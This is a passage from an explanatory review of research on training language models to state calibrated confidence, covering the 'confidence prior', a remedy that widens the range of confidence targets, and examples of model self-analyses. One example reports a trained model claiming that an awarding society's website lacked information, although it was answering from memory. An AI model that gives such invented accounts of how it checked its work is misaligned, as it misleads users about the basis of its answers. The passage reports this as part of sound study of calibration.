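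Ordinary training usually made calibration worse, with effects ranging from nothing to 14 points. It can also make calibration look better on the subject it trains. In Damani and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 53 points to 37 because its accuracy rose by 23 points, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Lee and Lee then had the models state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers. The reward penalised any confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and any mismatch between the two confidence ratings when the answer was right. This further reduced the error in areas the models had not been trained on, to between 16 and 19 points. Sorting improved for Qwen3-8B, to .69, but not for the other models.

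### Why confidence is slow to move

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gains in insight are weak because reinforcement learning can only reward answers a model produces, and models rarely produce answers with low confidence. In three recent small models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers had high confidence too. The researchers call this starting distribution of confidence the model's "confidence prior".

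They proved that the push towards any particular confidence level is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question, and states 95% in 98 tries out of 100 and 40% in the other two. By their formula, the push towards 40% is about a thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model stated the two numbers equally often. A model that is nearly always overconfident therefore gets only a weak push towards accurate confidence.

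When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence did not get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Between an easier set of mathematics problems and a harder one, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%. Confidence again changed much less than accuracy, this time within mathematics, the subject the model was trained on.

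The machines' "prior" is a habit of producing high numbers, which needn't be a belief about ability. It resembles the strongly held priors in Jansen and colleagues' model of people in that it changes slowly in response to evidence and flattens the line relating estimated to actual performance.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to widen the range of confidence levels the model uses before the reward training starts. They had the model answer each question 50 times and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a question 60% of the time, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model then trained on equal numbers of examples for every target. It learned to give low confidence to its wrong answers without learning to copy the faulty reasoning behind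 them. Wang and colleagues report that this preparation improved both calibration and sorting with five different reward methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. If other groups confirm it, the weak gains in insight would partly reflect how the earlier training worked rather than a limit on how well models can assess themselves.

### Caution for the wrong reason

The analyses that Damani and colleagues' model wrote about its own answers mix real insight with cautious wording. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the ordinary model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The model trained with the combined reward also named the wrong person, but with 25% confidence. Its analysis included a sensible reason for doubt, that the name was not well known in the field. The analysis also included a statement that the awarding society's website did not give the information,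 although the model was answering from memory.

A mathematics example is less encouraging. Five friends watched 91 films in total, some of them together, and the question was how many different films they saw. The model subtracted the repeats for the films that all five had watched and got 71. It then wrongly treated the films shared by smaller groups as already accounted for. The right answer was 63. The model's analysis described the approach as reasonable, cited possible ambiguity in the question, and gave 60% confidence. The model lowered its confidence but missed the mistake because it checked the work with the same wrong idea that had produced it, just as Kruger and Dunning's student judges "between you and I" by the same mistaken idea of grammar that produced the phrase.

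Damani and colleagues tested whether the analyses contained anything useful. They deleted the stated confidence and trained separate models to judge, from the remaining text, whether the answer was right. Small judges did better with text that included an analysis than with the ordinary model's text, which had none. A judge as large as the original model did equally well with either. So the analyses carry some information about errors, but a capable judge could already find it in the solution.

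More specific analyses seem to help. When the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, its sorting on mathematics rose from .67 to .78. But its accuracy in untrained areas fell from 51% to 44%, because it often reasoned its way to the right answer and then entered an unrelated number. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to enter arbitrary numbers recovered most of the loss.
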